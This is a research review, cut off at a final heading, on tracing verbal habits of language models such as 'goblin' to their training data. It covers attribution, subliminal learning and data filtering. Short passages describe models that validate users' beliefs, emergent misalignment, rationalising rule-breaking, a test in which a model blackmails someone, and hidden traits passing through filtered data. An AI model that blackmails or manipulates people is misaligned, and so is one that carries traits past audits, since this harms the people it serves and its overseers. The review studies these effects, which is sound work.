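Defining the concept in advance requires a guess about what the habit is. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a method from OpenAI that lets the model's own features suggest the answer. They use a sparse autoencoder to split a model's activations into features, or latents, typically about 2 million, each with its own direction. For each latent, they estimate how much less likely a given response would have been if that latent had been at its average level:

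attribution = −(g · d) × [(a − ā) · d].

Here d is the latent's direction, a is the vector of activations at one token of the prompt, ā is the average of a over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the response's loss with respect to a. The first factor measures how much the latent could make the response more likely, and the second measures how far the latent was above or below its average level. If the first factor is 0.5 and the latent is 3 units above its average, its attribution is 1.5. A latent with a first factor of 2 that was at its average level gets an attribution of zero, because its second factor is zero.

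Dupre la Tour and Mossing then subtract the attribution for a second response to the same prompt that doesn't show the behaviour, which cancels much of what the two responses share. They applied this to 35 pairs of responses from a model that had learned to give false health advice, and to 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same latent ranked first in both cases. It was associated with words such as "outrage" and "screaming", and strengthening it in ordinary models increased both kinds of bad behaviour.

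The method ranks features rather than training examples, so it can only do the first half of the search. To use it on "goblin", an investigator would collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, one with the word and one without, and find the latents with the largest difference. If the top latent represented small troublesome animals, or whimsy in general, the investigator would then look for training examples that activate it strongly. Finding the latents requires only the finished model, which is useful when earlier checkpoints are missing. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did not apply the method to a word, and OpenAI's account of the goblins describes score comparisons and a text search instead.

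### Predicting a habit from preference data

Researchers can also use latents to find a habit before training begins. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) ran a sparse autoencoder over the accepted and rejected responses in Dolci, the preference data for OLMo 3. They grouped latents that tend to be active together and sorted the preference pairs by topic. For each topic, they measured how much more often a group of latents was active in accepted responses than in rejected ones, then subtracted the same figure for all other topics. The subtraction corrects for differences across the whole dataset, such as longer accepted responses. A positive result predicts that DPO will make the feature those latents represent more common in responses on that topic.

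They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data and compared its answers before and after. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the groups of latents changed (R² = 0.9). A second version, which predicts changes for particular kinds of prompt, accounted for 58%. Many of those kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model noticeably. Both tests used prompts from Dolci itself, so the predictions may be less accurate for prompts unlike the training data.

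This approach can find habits that nobody suspected beforehand. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account of the same work, describes a group of fan-fiction requests in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The accepted responses contained the scene and the rejected ones were refusals, and after DPO the model wrote such scenes enthusiastically. It also learned to add web links to answers on sensitive topics, and nearly all the links were invented. Ai2 (2026), which released Dolci, points out that this kind of tracing depends on access to the individual responses, the intermediate checkpoints and the training recipe.

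Bhalla and colleagues also came close to testing a single word. In an experiment they call "Goblin Weave", they rewrote responses to 5% of the SFT prompts so that they brought up goblins, and added DPO pairs for 5% of the prompts in which only the accepted response did. The resulting model discussed goblins in about half of its answers to a set of standard test questions. Four different changes to training greatly reduced the habit:

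- **Token filtering** left the goblin passages out of the training signal.
- **Reward shaping** subtracted a goblin score from the reward.
- **Activation steering** added the goblin direction to the model's activations during training, so that the model had less to learn from the goblins in the data.
- **Inoculation prompting** asked for goblins in the training prompts, so that the model would link them to the request and not use them by default.

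This shows that an investigator who already knows about a tic can suppress it during training. It is much weaker evidence that the method would have found the goblins unaided, because the researchers planted them and built the goblin direction from separate, purpose-made examples. Also, five per cent of Dolci is about 13,000 pairs, and a real tic may come from far fewer. If the word is already known, counting it in accepted and rejected responses is simpler than using latents. Latents become useful when the habit takes several forms, such as goblins, raccoons and pigeons, which separate word counts would treat as unrelated.

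Bhalla and colleagues also studied habits that nobody had planted. DPO on Dolci made the model use more bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal lines and em dashes, all of which a program can count exactly. When the researchers tried to suppress one of these, the others usually declined as well. Simple probes trained to detect one kind of formatting had apparently learned to detect heavily formatted text in general. Individual latents were more selective but removed less of the habit, probably because a sparse autoencoder may split something like bold text into several latents for different contexts. A probe for "goblin" might likewise detect playfulness in general, in which case its top-ranked examples would include many cheerful answers with no creatures in them.

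## Can a habit come from data that never show it?

Text searches, probes and influence rankings usually end with someone reading the top examples for the unusual word, such as "goblin", or a related one, such as "raccoon". That would fail if the content of the examples that caused the habit were unrelated to it. Since 2025, researchers have shown that one model can pick up another's preference from unrelated text, such as lists of numbers, which they call subliminal learning. The effect is real but fragile, and so far they have shown it for preferences, not verbal tics.

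### Learning to love cats from numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design and repeat it with open models. It has four steps:

1. A system prompt tells one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
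2. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. SFT trains a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining replies. The student never sees the prompt about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each, and count the answers that contain "cat".

Some students name cats far more often than before, with answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Part of any such change may be chance. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* points out that fine-tuning on any data tends to shift answers to questions like "What is your favorite tree?", and warns that researchers may be tempted to concentrate on the traits that did transfer. A fair test therefore needs comparison students whose teachers had other preferences or none.

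The teacher and student also need to be closely related. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but it almost disappeared when they trained Alibaba's Qwen on numbers generated by GPT-4o, as Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) note in *Phantom Transfer*.

Even between copies of one model, whether a habit transfers depends on the details of training. Nief and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to each parameter matrix. The rank sets the size of the addition. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an addition of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, while the preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared when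 the researchers trained all the parameters instead.

The system prompt mattered as much. These are the shares of answers that named a wolf, for rank-32 students of a teacher model that favored wolves. The untrained model named a wolf in 8.9% of its answers.

| System prompt in fine-tuning | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt | Tested with no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
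| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |

Someone who tested the second student only with Qwen's usual prompt would conclude that the number lists had made it dislike wolves. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar dependence on the prompt when they trained small models to mention goblins under one persona prompt.

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. This explanation fits the open models they tested, but they can't tell whether it also explains the results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

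### Why unrelated text can be enough

A short calculation shows why the lists needn't mention cats. Let p(y) be the student's probability of writing a list y before training, and g(y) the gradient of ln p(y), the direction in which training on y moves the parameters. Treat the teacher as the same model with its parameters shifted by a small amount δ. The teacher then writes y with a probability of about p(y) × [1 + δ · g(y)], and the average step from training on its lists is

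Σ p(y) × [1 + δ · g(y)] × g(y) = Σ p(y) × [δ · g(y)] × g(y).

The 1 drops out because the probabilities must always add up to 1, which makes the average of g(y) zero. To see whether the remaining step goes towards the teacher, multiply it by δ:

Σ p(y) × [δ · g(y)]².

A sum of squares can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher on average, whatever the lists are about. If the teacher is a different model, each square becomes a product of two numbers, one from each model. These numbers may be only weakly related, so the sum can be near zero.

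The shift δ is a simplification, because a teacher with a system prompt has the same parameters as the student, but it seems reasonable. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that in two open models the system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector during fine-tuning. The student learned the vector for every trait tested, including those that never showed in its answers, so a student can move towards the teacher without sharing its favourite animal.

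The calculation also describes an average over infinitely many lists, and any one list carries very little information about δ. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples. Even the average step doesn't point exactly along δ, because the sum gives more weight to directions in which g(y) varies a lot. Correcting for this weighting brought the student's learned direction substantially closer to the teacher's.

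### A judge's scores as the only channel

In all of these experiments, the student imitates text that the teacher wrote. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) instead trained each student only on its own output. The students were a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion. A judge scored each attempt, and GRPO made the attempts that scored above their group's average more likely.

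The student wrote a list of either invented words or numbers such as 3.47, and the rules blocked the names of the animals under study. The judge was the student's starting model, either given a system prompt saying that it loved elephants (or another animal) or fine-tuned to have that preference. The judge's score for a list was the log-probability it gave that list.

Such a judge changes the student in many ways that have nothing to do with elephants, for instance by rewarding typical-looking lists. Kim and Choi therefore ran the training in pairs. Both runs started from the same weights and used the same prompts, but the second judge preferred a different animal. They measured the student's preference B as the log-probability of the first animal's name minus that of the second, averaged over 40 test items. Transfer is then

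S = ½ × [(change in B under the first judge) − (change in B under the second judge)].

Kim and Choi tested 48 combinations of two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They excluded two combinations because the student wrote too few valid lists. They found transfer in 17 of the other 46 at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one of the 17 is likely to be a false alarm. In six of the 17, the lists contained only numbers.

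The effects were small. In Kim and Choi's example, S = 0.035, the ratio between the two animals' probabilities is e^0.07, or about 1.07, times as high after one judge as after the other. Across the 17 cells, this factor ranged from 1.02 to 1.18. If a student had been equally likely to name either animal, a factor of 1.07 would make the split about 52 to 48.

Kim and Choi break the process into four stages, each of which can fail separately.

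| Stage | What has to happen | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Emission | Judges with different favourites disagree about the same lists more than judges with the same favourite do | Present in 45 of 46 cells |
| Absorption | The lists that a judge favours are ones that would push the student towards the judge's animal | Varied in strength, and sometimes pointed the wrong way |
| Transfer | The pushes add up over 80 updates | Established in 17 cells |
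| Behaviour | The shift reaches the answers that the student writes | A change in 2 of the 12 cells where they sampled answers, and neither is secure after correcting for the number of tests |

Emission had ordinary causes. Judges gave slightly higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. For numbers, the judge favoured larger or smaller ones depending on the animal in the prompt, regardless of the animal's real size.

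Absorption depends on the student as well as the judge. For the first update,

S ≈ η × Σ d(c) × k(c),

where η is the size of the training step, d(c) is half the difference between the two judges' standardized scores for a list c, and k(c) is how much reinforcing c would push the student towards the first animal. Suppose d is +0.2 for one list and −0.2 for another. If k is 0.5 for the first list and 0.1 for the second, the sum is 0.08 and the student moves towards the judge's favourite. If the two values of k are the other way round, the sum is −0.08 and the student moves away from it.

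Kim and Choi tested whether the judges' differences caused the transfer by removing only the part of the score on which they differed. In two cells, both judges scored every list, and the students were trained on the average of the two scores. The students changed as much overall as before, but the transfer disappeared. The removed part had made up only a few per cent of the variation in the reward, so someone checking the scores as a whole would hardly have noticed it.

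In six cells, Kim and Choi replaced "You love" in the judge's prompt with "You hate" or with a neutral mention of having read about the animal. Transfer appeared in five of the six cells with love, three with hate and two with the neutral mention. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from naming the animal in the prompt, whatever attitude it expresses. By the same logic, telling a judge to penalise goblins could in principle nudge the student towards the word, though nobody has tested that.

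The judge had to be closely related to the student, just as a teacher that generates number lists must be. When Kim and Choi used judges from the other model family, emission was still present in 45 cells, but transfer reached their threshold in none. Larger judges from either family also failed in all 16 combinations tried. They seemed to favour different lists, which didn't push the student in the right direction.

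Kim and Choi present this as a risk in the most common form of reinforcement learning for language models, a claim that goes somewhat beyond the experiment. In ordinary use, a judge often gives a score or picks a winner, which carries much less information than an exact log-probability for every list. Judges also usually grade answers to real questions, where quality would account for more of the score than it does with invented words.

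They did find that the effect isn't limited to animals. With judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, transfer was present at the end of training in six of 12 cells, although in two of those six the student had moved away from what the judge liked. The choices implied by the scores shifted by at most about one percentage point.

### Random numbers without a teacher

In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) took 19,990 prompts that asked for more numbers and filled in the replies with a random number generator. They used no teacher or judge, so the data could not contain anyone's preference.

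They first trained Llama-3.2-1B on all the numbers. They then scored each number in the replies by its influence on the model naming an elephant rather than one of 16 other animals. They trained a fresh copy on the same replies but masked the numbers whose scores weighed most against elephant. The model still read the masked numbers as part of the list but wasn't trained to predict them.

| Share of numbers masked | Answers naming an elephant |
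|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 17% |
| 1% | 22% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 27% | 80% |
| 50% | 92% |

Masking the most pro-elephant numbers instead lowered the figure to 1% or less, while masking numbers at random left it at 18–21%. With 27% of the numbers masked, the method also raised the figure for cats from 2% to 54% and for wolves from 4% to 45%, but hardly changed it for polar bears.

The most natural reading is that each number pushes the model slightly towards or away from elephants, and that these pushes cancel out in random data, so masking the numbers that push one way leaves a net push the other way. When Long and Paulo masked one tenth of the ranking at a time, the elephant rate rose steadily from one end of the ranking to the other, so the effect didn't depend on a few special numbers. They write that they are unsure why the method works, and call the post a preliminary note.

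The numbers contain no code for "elephant" that a person could learn to read. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between two training runs of the same model with different seeds. Scores from the untrained model also worked much worse than scores from the model already trained on the numbers, raising the rate of "elephant" answers only to about 25–28%. A list of suspicious numbers from one model would therefore be little help in checking data meant for another.

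The result is encouraging for data attribution. Influence scores have a mixed record when researchers check them by retraining, but here they correctly predicted the direction of a change that no one reading the data could have guessed. The setting was favorable, since the investigators knew the target in advance and could mask tens of thousands of numbers at once.

### Does Phantom Transfer depend on meaning?

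Draganov and colleagues showed that a teacher model's positive bias toward a subject, such as the United Kingdom, can pass to students from other model families through ordinary questions and answers, even after filters remove every example that looks suspicious. Such questions and answers are closer to real fine-tuning data than number lists are. The transfer between model families also doesn't fit the explanation that teacher and student must share a starting point.

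They suggest that models learn similar associations from their pretraining text, so that a phrase or a way of framing an answer is weakly associated with the same subject in all of them. One of the filters removed answers that were British only in their wording, such as a party list that included "bin liners", but fainter hints may have got through. The preference also remained when another model paraphrased every answer, which would disrupt an exact pattern of words more than a slant in the content. If this explanation is right, the data do show the habit, but too weakly for anyone to notice in a single example.

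Alternatively, the student may infer what sort of assistant would write such answers and take on that assistant's other traits. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* discusses this idea for habits that Gemini models inherit from one another. This explanation is hard to separate from the first, since faint hints of meaning could be what identifies the assistant.

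*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) reports a method that identifies the hidden trait in the Phantom Transfer data without being told what to look for. The data must therefore contain a trace that a program can recover. This makes it somewhat more plausible that the data carry the trait through subtle meaning, but a program might also recover a statistical pattern that means nothing to a reader. Draganov and colleagues consider it an open question which features cause the effect.

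### What a clean search leaves open

A dataset could have made the model more likely to say "goblin" even if a keyword search finds no "goblin" in it. A reward can also make a word more likely without ever having scored it. In Kim and Choi's experiment, the rules kept the animals' names out of every valid list, so an audit would have had nothing to compare.

An investigator who suspects this route should first check where the data came from. If an earlier model wrote the answers, the investigator can check whether that model had the habit and which system prompt it used. The next step is to retrain the student on the same prompts, with answers from an unrelated model that doesn't overuse the word. If the habit goes away, the original answers were responsible, even if none of them contains the word. The investigator should also test the student under the system prompt from its fine-tuning,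 since the mentions of wolves in Nief and colleagues' experiment nearly disappeared without it.

An investigator can run some of the checks on a judge before training. This involves giving two copies of the judge different preferences, having both score the same sample of the student's answers, and calculating whether the answers on which they disagree would push the student in either direction. In Kim and Choi's tests with rude, harsh and persuasive judges, the three conditions with the weakest alignment between judge and student showed no transfer at any point. Using a judge from another model family is a simpler precaution, though Phantom Transfer shows that this doesn't rule out every hidden influence.

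Nobody has traced a verbal tic in a commercial chatbot to subliminal learning. Experiments on subliminal learning concern preferences and dispositions, mostly in small models, and in the main tests researchers ask the model about the preference directly. A model that answers "elephant" when asked for its favourite animal may never mention elephants when answering questions on unrelated topics.

The closest case in a commercial model is Gemini's tendency to doubt that the year is 2026. Google DeepMind trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written to 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data, and the student picked up the doubt. It did not pick up the doubt when trained on other models' answers to the same prompts. But Google DeepMind counts this as evidence against subliminal learning, because the teacher and student did not start from the same parameters. Training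 on another model's answers can also pass on habits of reasoning. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (koghuashvili, 2026) found that students learned to rationalise breaking a rule, in some cases from examples in which no answer would have broken one. Those examples included the teacher's written reasoning, so they may well have shown the habit in a milder form.

The small size of the effect is another reason for doubt. If a word appears in one of every 2,000 responses and a judge's hidden preference raises that rate by 7%, an investigator would need about 6.6 million responses from each model to detect the change, compared with 47,000 if the rate doubled. Longer training might produce a larger effect, but not reliably. Kim and Choi found that the direction of the push often changed during a run, and late in training it matched the direction of the final transfer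 in only 51 of 102 recorded pairs of runs.

OpenAI found "goblin" in its fine-tuning data, along with a reward that favoured the word, so subliminal learning isn't needed to explain that habit. Subliminal learning is a more plausible explanation when a model starts repeating a word after training on another model's answers that contain neither the word nor anything like it.

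## Why can the habit survive when the suspected data are removed?

The suspected examples may have contributed to the habit even if removing them and retraining makes the word no rarer than removing the same number of random examples does. The remaining data may be enough to teach the habit without them. This is more likely when developers train on text from earlier models, which can carry the same habit into several datasets and stages of training.

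### How recycled text spreads a word

OLMo 3 is an example of a model that could pick up such a habit from many sources. According to its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), sources labelled as synthetic supply about 57% of the mid-training tokens. Five of those percentage points are Flan, a collection built from templates and older benchmarks, but language models wrote or rewrote much of the rest. Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrote maths pages, GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into quiz questions, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote reasoning about maths and code. The mix also includes Tülu 3's fine-tuning examples and reasoning by QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model.

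QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 also wrote most of the SFT responses. A phrase that QwQ-32B overuses could therefore enter OLMo 3 during mid-training and again during SFT, and removing it from the SFT data would leave the mid-training copies in place. The developers discarded SFT examples that mentioned other AI developers, repeated themselves excessively or contained too many Chinese characters. Those filters catch obvious signs of another model, but they would miss an unneeded metaphor.

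When a company reuses its own models' output, a word can also become more common with each generation. A simple formula illustrates this, though nobody has fitted it to a real model. Let d be the share of training examples that contain the word, and d₀ the share in fresh text. Let s be the synthetic share, meaning the fraction of the examples that the previous model wrote. Finally, let a be the amplification, which is how many times as often a model uses the word as its training data do. The next model's training data then contain the word at the rate

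d′ = (1 − s)d₀ + s × a × d.

Suppose half the data are synthetic (s = 0.5) and each model uses the word 1.5 times as often as its data do (a = 1.5). If the word starts in 0.10% of examples (d₀), its rate in the data rises to 0.125%, then 0.144%, and settles at 0.20%. The models then use it in 0.30% of their responses. In general, the rate in the data settles at d₀ × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − s × a).

If s × a is 1 or more, the rate keeps growing until the word is so common that a has to fall.

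| Generation | Rate with s = 0.5, a = 1.5 | Rate with s = 0.8, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.125% | 0.14% |
| 5 | 0.18% | 0.40% |
| 10 | 0.19% | 1.14% |
| Later | Settles at 0.20% | Keeps growing |

If the developer finds the original source and deletes every use of the word from the fresh text, d₀ becomes zero. In the first case, the recycled text still carries the word, and its rate falls by only a quarter per generation, from 0.20% to 0.15% and then 0.11%. In the second case, the rate keeps growing even with the source removed.

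Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, analysed a similar process. In their model, each round adds m new examples from people and k from the latest model to a growing dataset. If each trained model differs from its own training data by at most δ on some measure, such as the share of toxic text, then the total drift away from the human data never exceeds

δ × (m + k) ÷ m.

With equal numbers of human and model examples, the limit is 2δ, however many rounds there are. This result is more reassuring than the formula above because it caps the error each generation can add. With a constant multiplier, the error grows as the word becomes more common.

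How a model chooses its output affects the size of that error. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photos that could equally show a nurse or a doctor, in a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors. A model that samples labels in proportion to their probability keeps the ratio at two to one, but a model that always picks the likelier label labels all of these photos "nurse". In their experiments with text, toxicity and repetition grew over the rounds, and sampling was much more stable than beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. Keeping only high-scoring rollouts for SFT also departs from plain sampling. If the score favours "goblin", the kept rollouts will contain the word more often than the model's ordinary output, which raises a. OpenAI partly blames this kind of loop for the spread of "goblin".

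### Why redundant examples look harmless

A second invented formula shows what happens when many examples teach the same thing. Suppose n examples carry a habit, and its strength, as a share of the maximum, is

1 − e^(−n/500).

The first few hundred examples produce most of the habit's strength, and later ones add little. With 4,000 examples, the strength is 99.97%. Removing 1,000 of them lowers it to 99.75%, a drop no test would detect. The investigator would have to remove about 3,650 examples, or 91%, to halve the habit. If a search found three-quarters of the responsible examples, removing them would still leave the habit at 86%.

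This redundancy is a serious problem for attribution methods that score examples one at a time. A leave-one-out score is the change from removing only one example. Here it is about 0.00007 percentage points, so the scores of all 4,000 examples add up to less than 0.3 points, even though together they produce the entire habit. Influence scores have the same weakness.

Shapley values, from game theory, divide the credit differently. An example's Shapley value is how much it strengthens the habit when added to the training data, averaged over every order in which the examples could be added. An example adds almost nothing if it comes late, but every example comes early in some orders, when it adds a lot. In this illustration the examples are interchangeable, so each gets 1/4,000 of the total, or 0.025 points, about 370 times its leave-one-out score.

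Shapley values always add up to the total effect, so they would show that the group matters. But they poorly predict the effect of deleting data, as a batch of 1,000 of these examples illustrates.

| Measure for 1,000 of the 4,000 examples | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Sum of leave-one-out scores | 0.07 |
| Sum of Shapley values | 25 |
| Drop in the habit when the investigator removes the batch | 0.2 |
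| Rise in the habit when the batch is the only source | 86 |

Calculating Shapley values exactly would also mean retraining on every possible subset of the data. Removing a whole group and retraining once takes far less compute and measures a real effect, but the group has to include nearly all the responsible examples. Google DeepMind likewise says that attribution in general works well for behaviours that depend on a few examples, but poorly for those that any large enough part of the data would produce.

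### Filtering OLMo 3's fine-tuning data

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee tested how well removing training data works on habits that nobody had planted. To save computing power, they used a reduced version of OLMo 3's fine-tuning. They trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on the mid-trained 7-billion-parameter model, using about 25,000 examples, roughly 1% of the SFT data.

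They chose seven behaviours that were more common after this training. The model used bold and other formatting, presented both sides of an issue, cited ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaned liberal, leaned towards the Chinese government's positions, told users that their feelings were valid, and refused harmful requests while steering the user elsewhere. For each behaviour they wrote 100 test questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers. They then ranked all 25,000 examples using four families of methods:

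- An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read each example and scored it from −5 to 5 for its likely influence on the behaviour.
- A probe scored the model's activations on each example. To build it, they had the larger OLMo 3 model write responses that showed the behaviour strongly and responses that showed its opposite.
- Activation methods compared how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on the test questions with how it had shifted them on each example.
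- EK-FAC estimated each example's influence from gradients.

For each ranking, Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% of the examples, retrained the model and repeated the tests, then did the same with the top 25%. As a control, they removed equal numbers at random. For most behaviours, removing the top-ranked examples reduced the behaviour no more than random removal did. The clear exception was refusal, which became less common when they removed the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest. The probe for ethical frameworks also seemed to work, but the resulting model scored low on the other behaviours too, as if fine-tuning had barely changed it.

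They also removed data in steps to test the behaviour of presenting both sides. It declined at the same pace whether the judge picked the examples to remove or they were picked at random.

"Your feelings are valid" is the closest of the seven behaviours to a verbal tic. Only 50 of the training examples, about 0.2%, combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Yet the model used the phrase just as much after the removal of 2,500 examples that the methods had ranked highest for this behaviour.

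That is less conclusive than it sounds, because the post doesn't report how many of the 50 were among the 2,500. The judge was instructed to look for indirect influence and ignore the example's topic, and its prompt listed signs such as deference and hedging. The judge may have ranked a deferential answer about software above one that contained the phrase. Deleting every example with the phrase would have been a more direct test, and a text search could do this in seconds. Murray and colleagues ran a test like this on "I hope it is correct".

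### Did the methods work at all?

Rosser and Lee checked their methods on a case with a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on such advice can make a model give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

| Method | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
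|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 0% |

Removing a random half of the bad examples reduced misaligned answers by only about a quarter, as expected if the examples were redundant. But some bad examples evidently mattered more than others, because EK-FAC removed more of them than the activation method yet left twice as many misaligned answers. The formula doesn't account for this difference because it treats all 4,000 examples as interchangeable.

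The check shows that the judge and the probe can find a distinct cause. But the check was much easier than the main experiment, because half the data were bad and all the bad examples were of one kind. A judge that passes it might still miss a weak influence spread over thousands of ordinary answers.

Next, they trained the model on narrow slices of the data. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone increased every behaviour except refusal, although bold text and validating feelings increased less than with the full data. Coding problems presumably contain very few reassurances about feelings, so the examples that display a behaviour can't be its only source.

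Refusal didn't rise at all in this model. It returned when Rosser and Lee added back the quarter of the data that the judge or probe had linked most closely to refusal. The added data also contained more ordinary conversation than the coding problems did, so a run with an equal number of other chat examples would have made the evidence stronger. Even so, this result and the removal result together are good evidence that those examples taught the model to refuse.

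Refusal may have been the exception because its examples are concentrated in a small part of the data. Prompts from the three safety datasets account for about 4% of OLMo 3's SFT examples, so removing a well-chosen 10% could take out nearly all of them. A habit like presenting both sides can appear in an answer on almost any subject, so its examples are not confined to a similarly small block.

The experiment on bold text is the hardest to explain. Rosser and Lee deleted the marks that produce bold from the training data, and the retrained model used bold in as many answers as before. The edited text should have made bold less likely, because it trains the model to write something else wherever the model would have started a bold phrase.

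### Was the habit already there?

Rosser and Lee consider two explanations. The model may have learned the behaviours before SFT, as part of one or more assistant characters that almost any chat-like training brings out. Alternatively, SFT may teach the behaviours through faint hints spread over so many examples that no ranking can isolate them. They lean towards the first explanation for most of the seven behaviours.

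Their best evidence is a version of the shared-prefix test. They took responses from the official fine-tuned OLMo 3, cut each one off just before the behaviour appeared, and had both that model and the mid-trained model continue it. The mid-trained model also went on to show most of the behaviours. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, so SFT seems to have taught those two.

A simpler check gave a similar result. Starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay" moved its scores towards those of the fine-tuned model, and for some behaviours the difference disappeared. Gaps remained for bold text, refusal and validating feelings, the same three behaviours that had appeared less strongly after training on code alone.

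If mid-training is responsible, filtering should work better on a model that skipped it. Rosser and Lee tested this with two behaviours (presenting both sides and validating feelings). They started from the checkpoint at the end of pretraining and trained four times as long. Filtering was somewhat more effective, especially for validating feelings at 10% removal, but they still found it surprisingly weak. Training on narrow slices of data also reproduced the behaviours less fully than before. Mid-training is therefore probably part of the explanation, along with some teaching spread diffusely across the data.

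The reduced model is a weakness of the whole study. Only 49% of its responses scored above zero on a test of whether they were usable answers from an assistant, compared with 98% for the official fine-tuned model and 14.5% for the mid-trained one. Off-topic responses are unlikely to present both sides of a question. Removing any examples could make the model a worse assistant and lower several scores at once, which may partly explain why random removal did as well as removal based on the rankings.

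One reader of the post tried a quick replication of the bold experiment with Claude's help and found that removing bold from the right data did reduce the habit. The reader believed that the original experiment had cleaned only the coding data, although the post describes deleting every mark. The reader's mid-trained model also used bold more often before SFT, in 69% of answers when given a chat template, compared with 29% in the original, so there was much less of the habit for SFT to explain. The reader warned that the replication might contain subtle errors and asked for the code. Until someone repeats the experiment carefully, the claim that removing bold from the data doesn't help is too uncertain to rely on.

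Another reader called the title misleading, and the person replying accepted that the findings don't apply to filtering pretraining data. The findings also don't show that filtering data after pretraining generally fails. For example, Goodfire removed most of a harmful behaviour by dropping preference pairs, although that behaviour arose during DPO and was much narrower.

How much of this applies to "goblin" depends on how specific the word is to one family of models. Many kinds of chat data could bring out the habits of using bold and presenting both sides, because many chatbots do both. Few chatbots mention goblins when explaining a software bug, so ordinary coding examples from an unrelated model are unlikely to teach the word. The results are more worrying for words that many models overuse, such as "delve", since several of the models that write training data may share the habit.

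### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

Google DeepMind had the same difficulty with Gemini 3 Flash's habit of doubting that the year is 2026. Of the 10,000 prompts it used, 734 had answers that mentioned a date. The trained model doubted the date when Gemini 3.1 Pro answered those 734 prompts and OLMo 3's usual sources answered the rest, but not when the sources were swapped. Yet removing the 734 prompts and keeping Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to all the others had almost no effect on the habit.

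Google DeepMind interprets this as the model, without examples about dates, falling back on similar behaviour in the remaining answers, which reflect the habits of whoever wrote them. Answers about dates from another model give the model a different behaviour to learn instead.

The same researchers studied a contrived test in which a model has the chance to blackmail someone. Swapping the answers to 540 roleplay prompts also controlled this behaviour, and dropping them again did little. Several other small sets of Gemini answers also made blackmail more common, including one of 89 refusals. That looks like real redundancy, with more than one small part of the data able to produce the behaviour.

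In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared deletion with replacement more systematically. They used EK-FAC to rank SFT examples by their influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. In four open models, they took 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking and deleted those examples, doubled their weight, or rewrote the responses. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses so that they declined to answer made the models decline more often, and rewriting them so that they answered had the opposite effect. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

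The researchers repeated the test with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. These are its scores on HarmBench, a set of such requests, where a higher score means a safer model.

| Change to the selected examples | Examples that EK-FAC ranked as most helpful to refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite them to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

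Rewriting the top-ranked examples showed that they had an unusually strong influence on refusal. Deleting them hurt refusal no more than deleting random examples, so the deletion test alone would have made the ranking seem useless.

However, changing a behavior by rewriting training examples doesn't show that the original examples caused it. Rewriting random examples also lowered the score a good deal, although most of them presumably had little to do with why the model refused harmful requests. If an investigator replaces every goblin metaphor with a plain sentence and the word disappears, the replacement is a good repair. But the original metaphors may not have caused the habit, because new examples can suppress a habit that came from somewhere else. The investigator therefore needs to compare the result with the effect of rewriting random examples.

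### Tests that allow for redundancy

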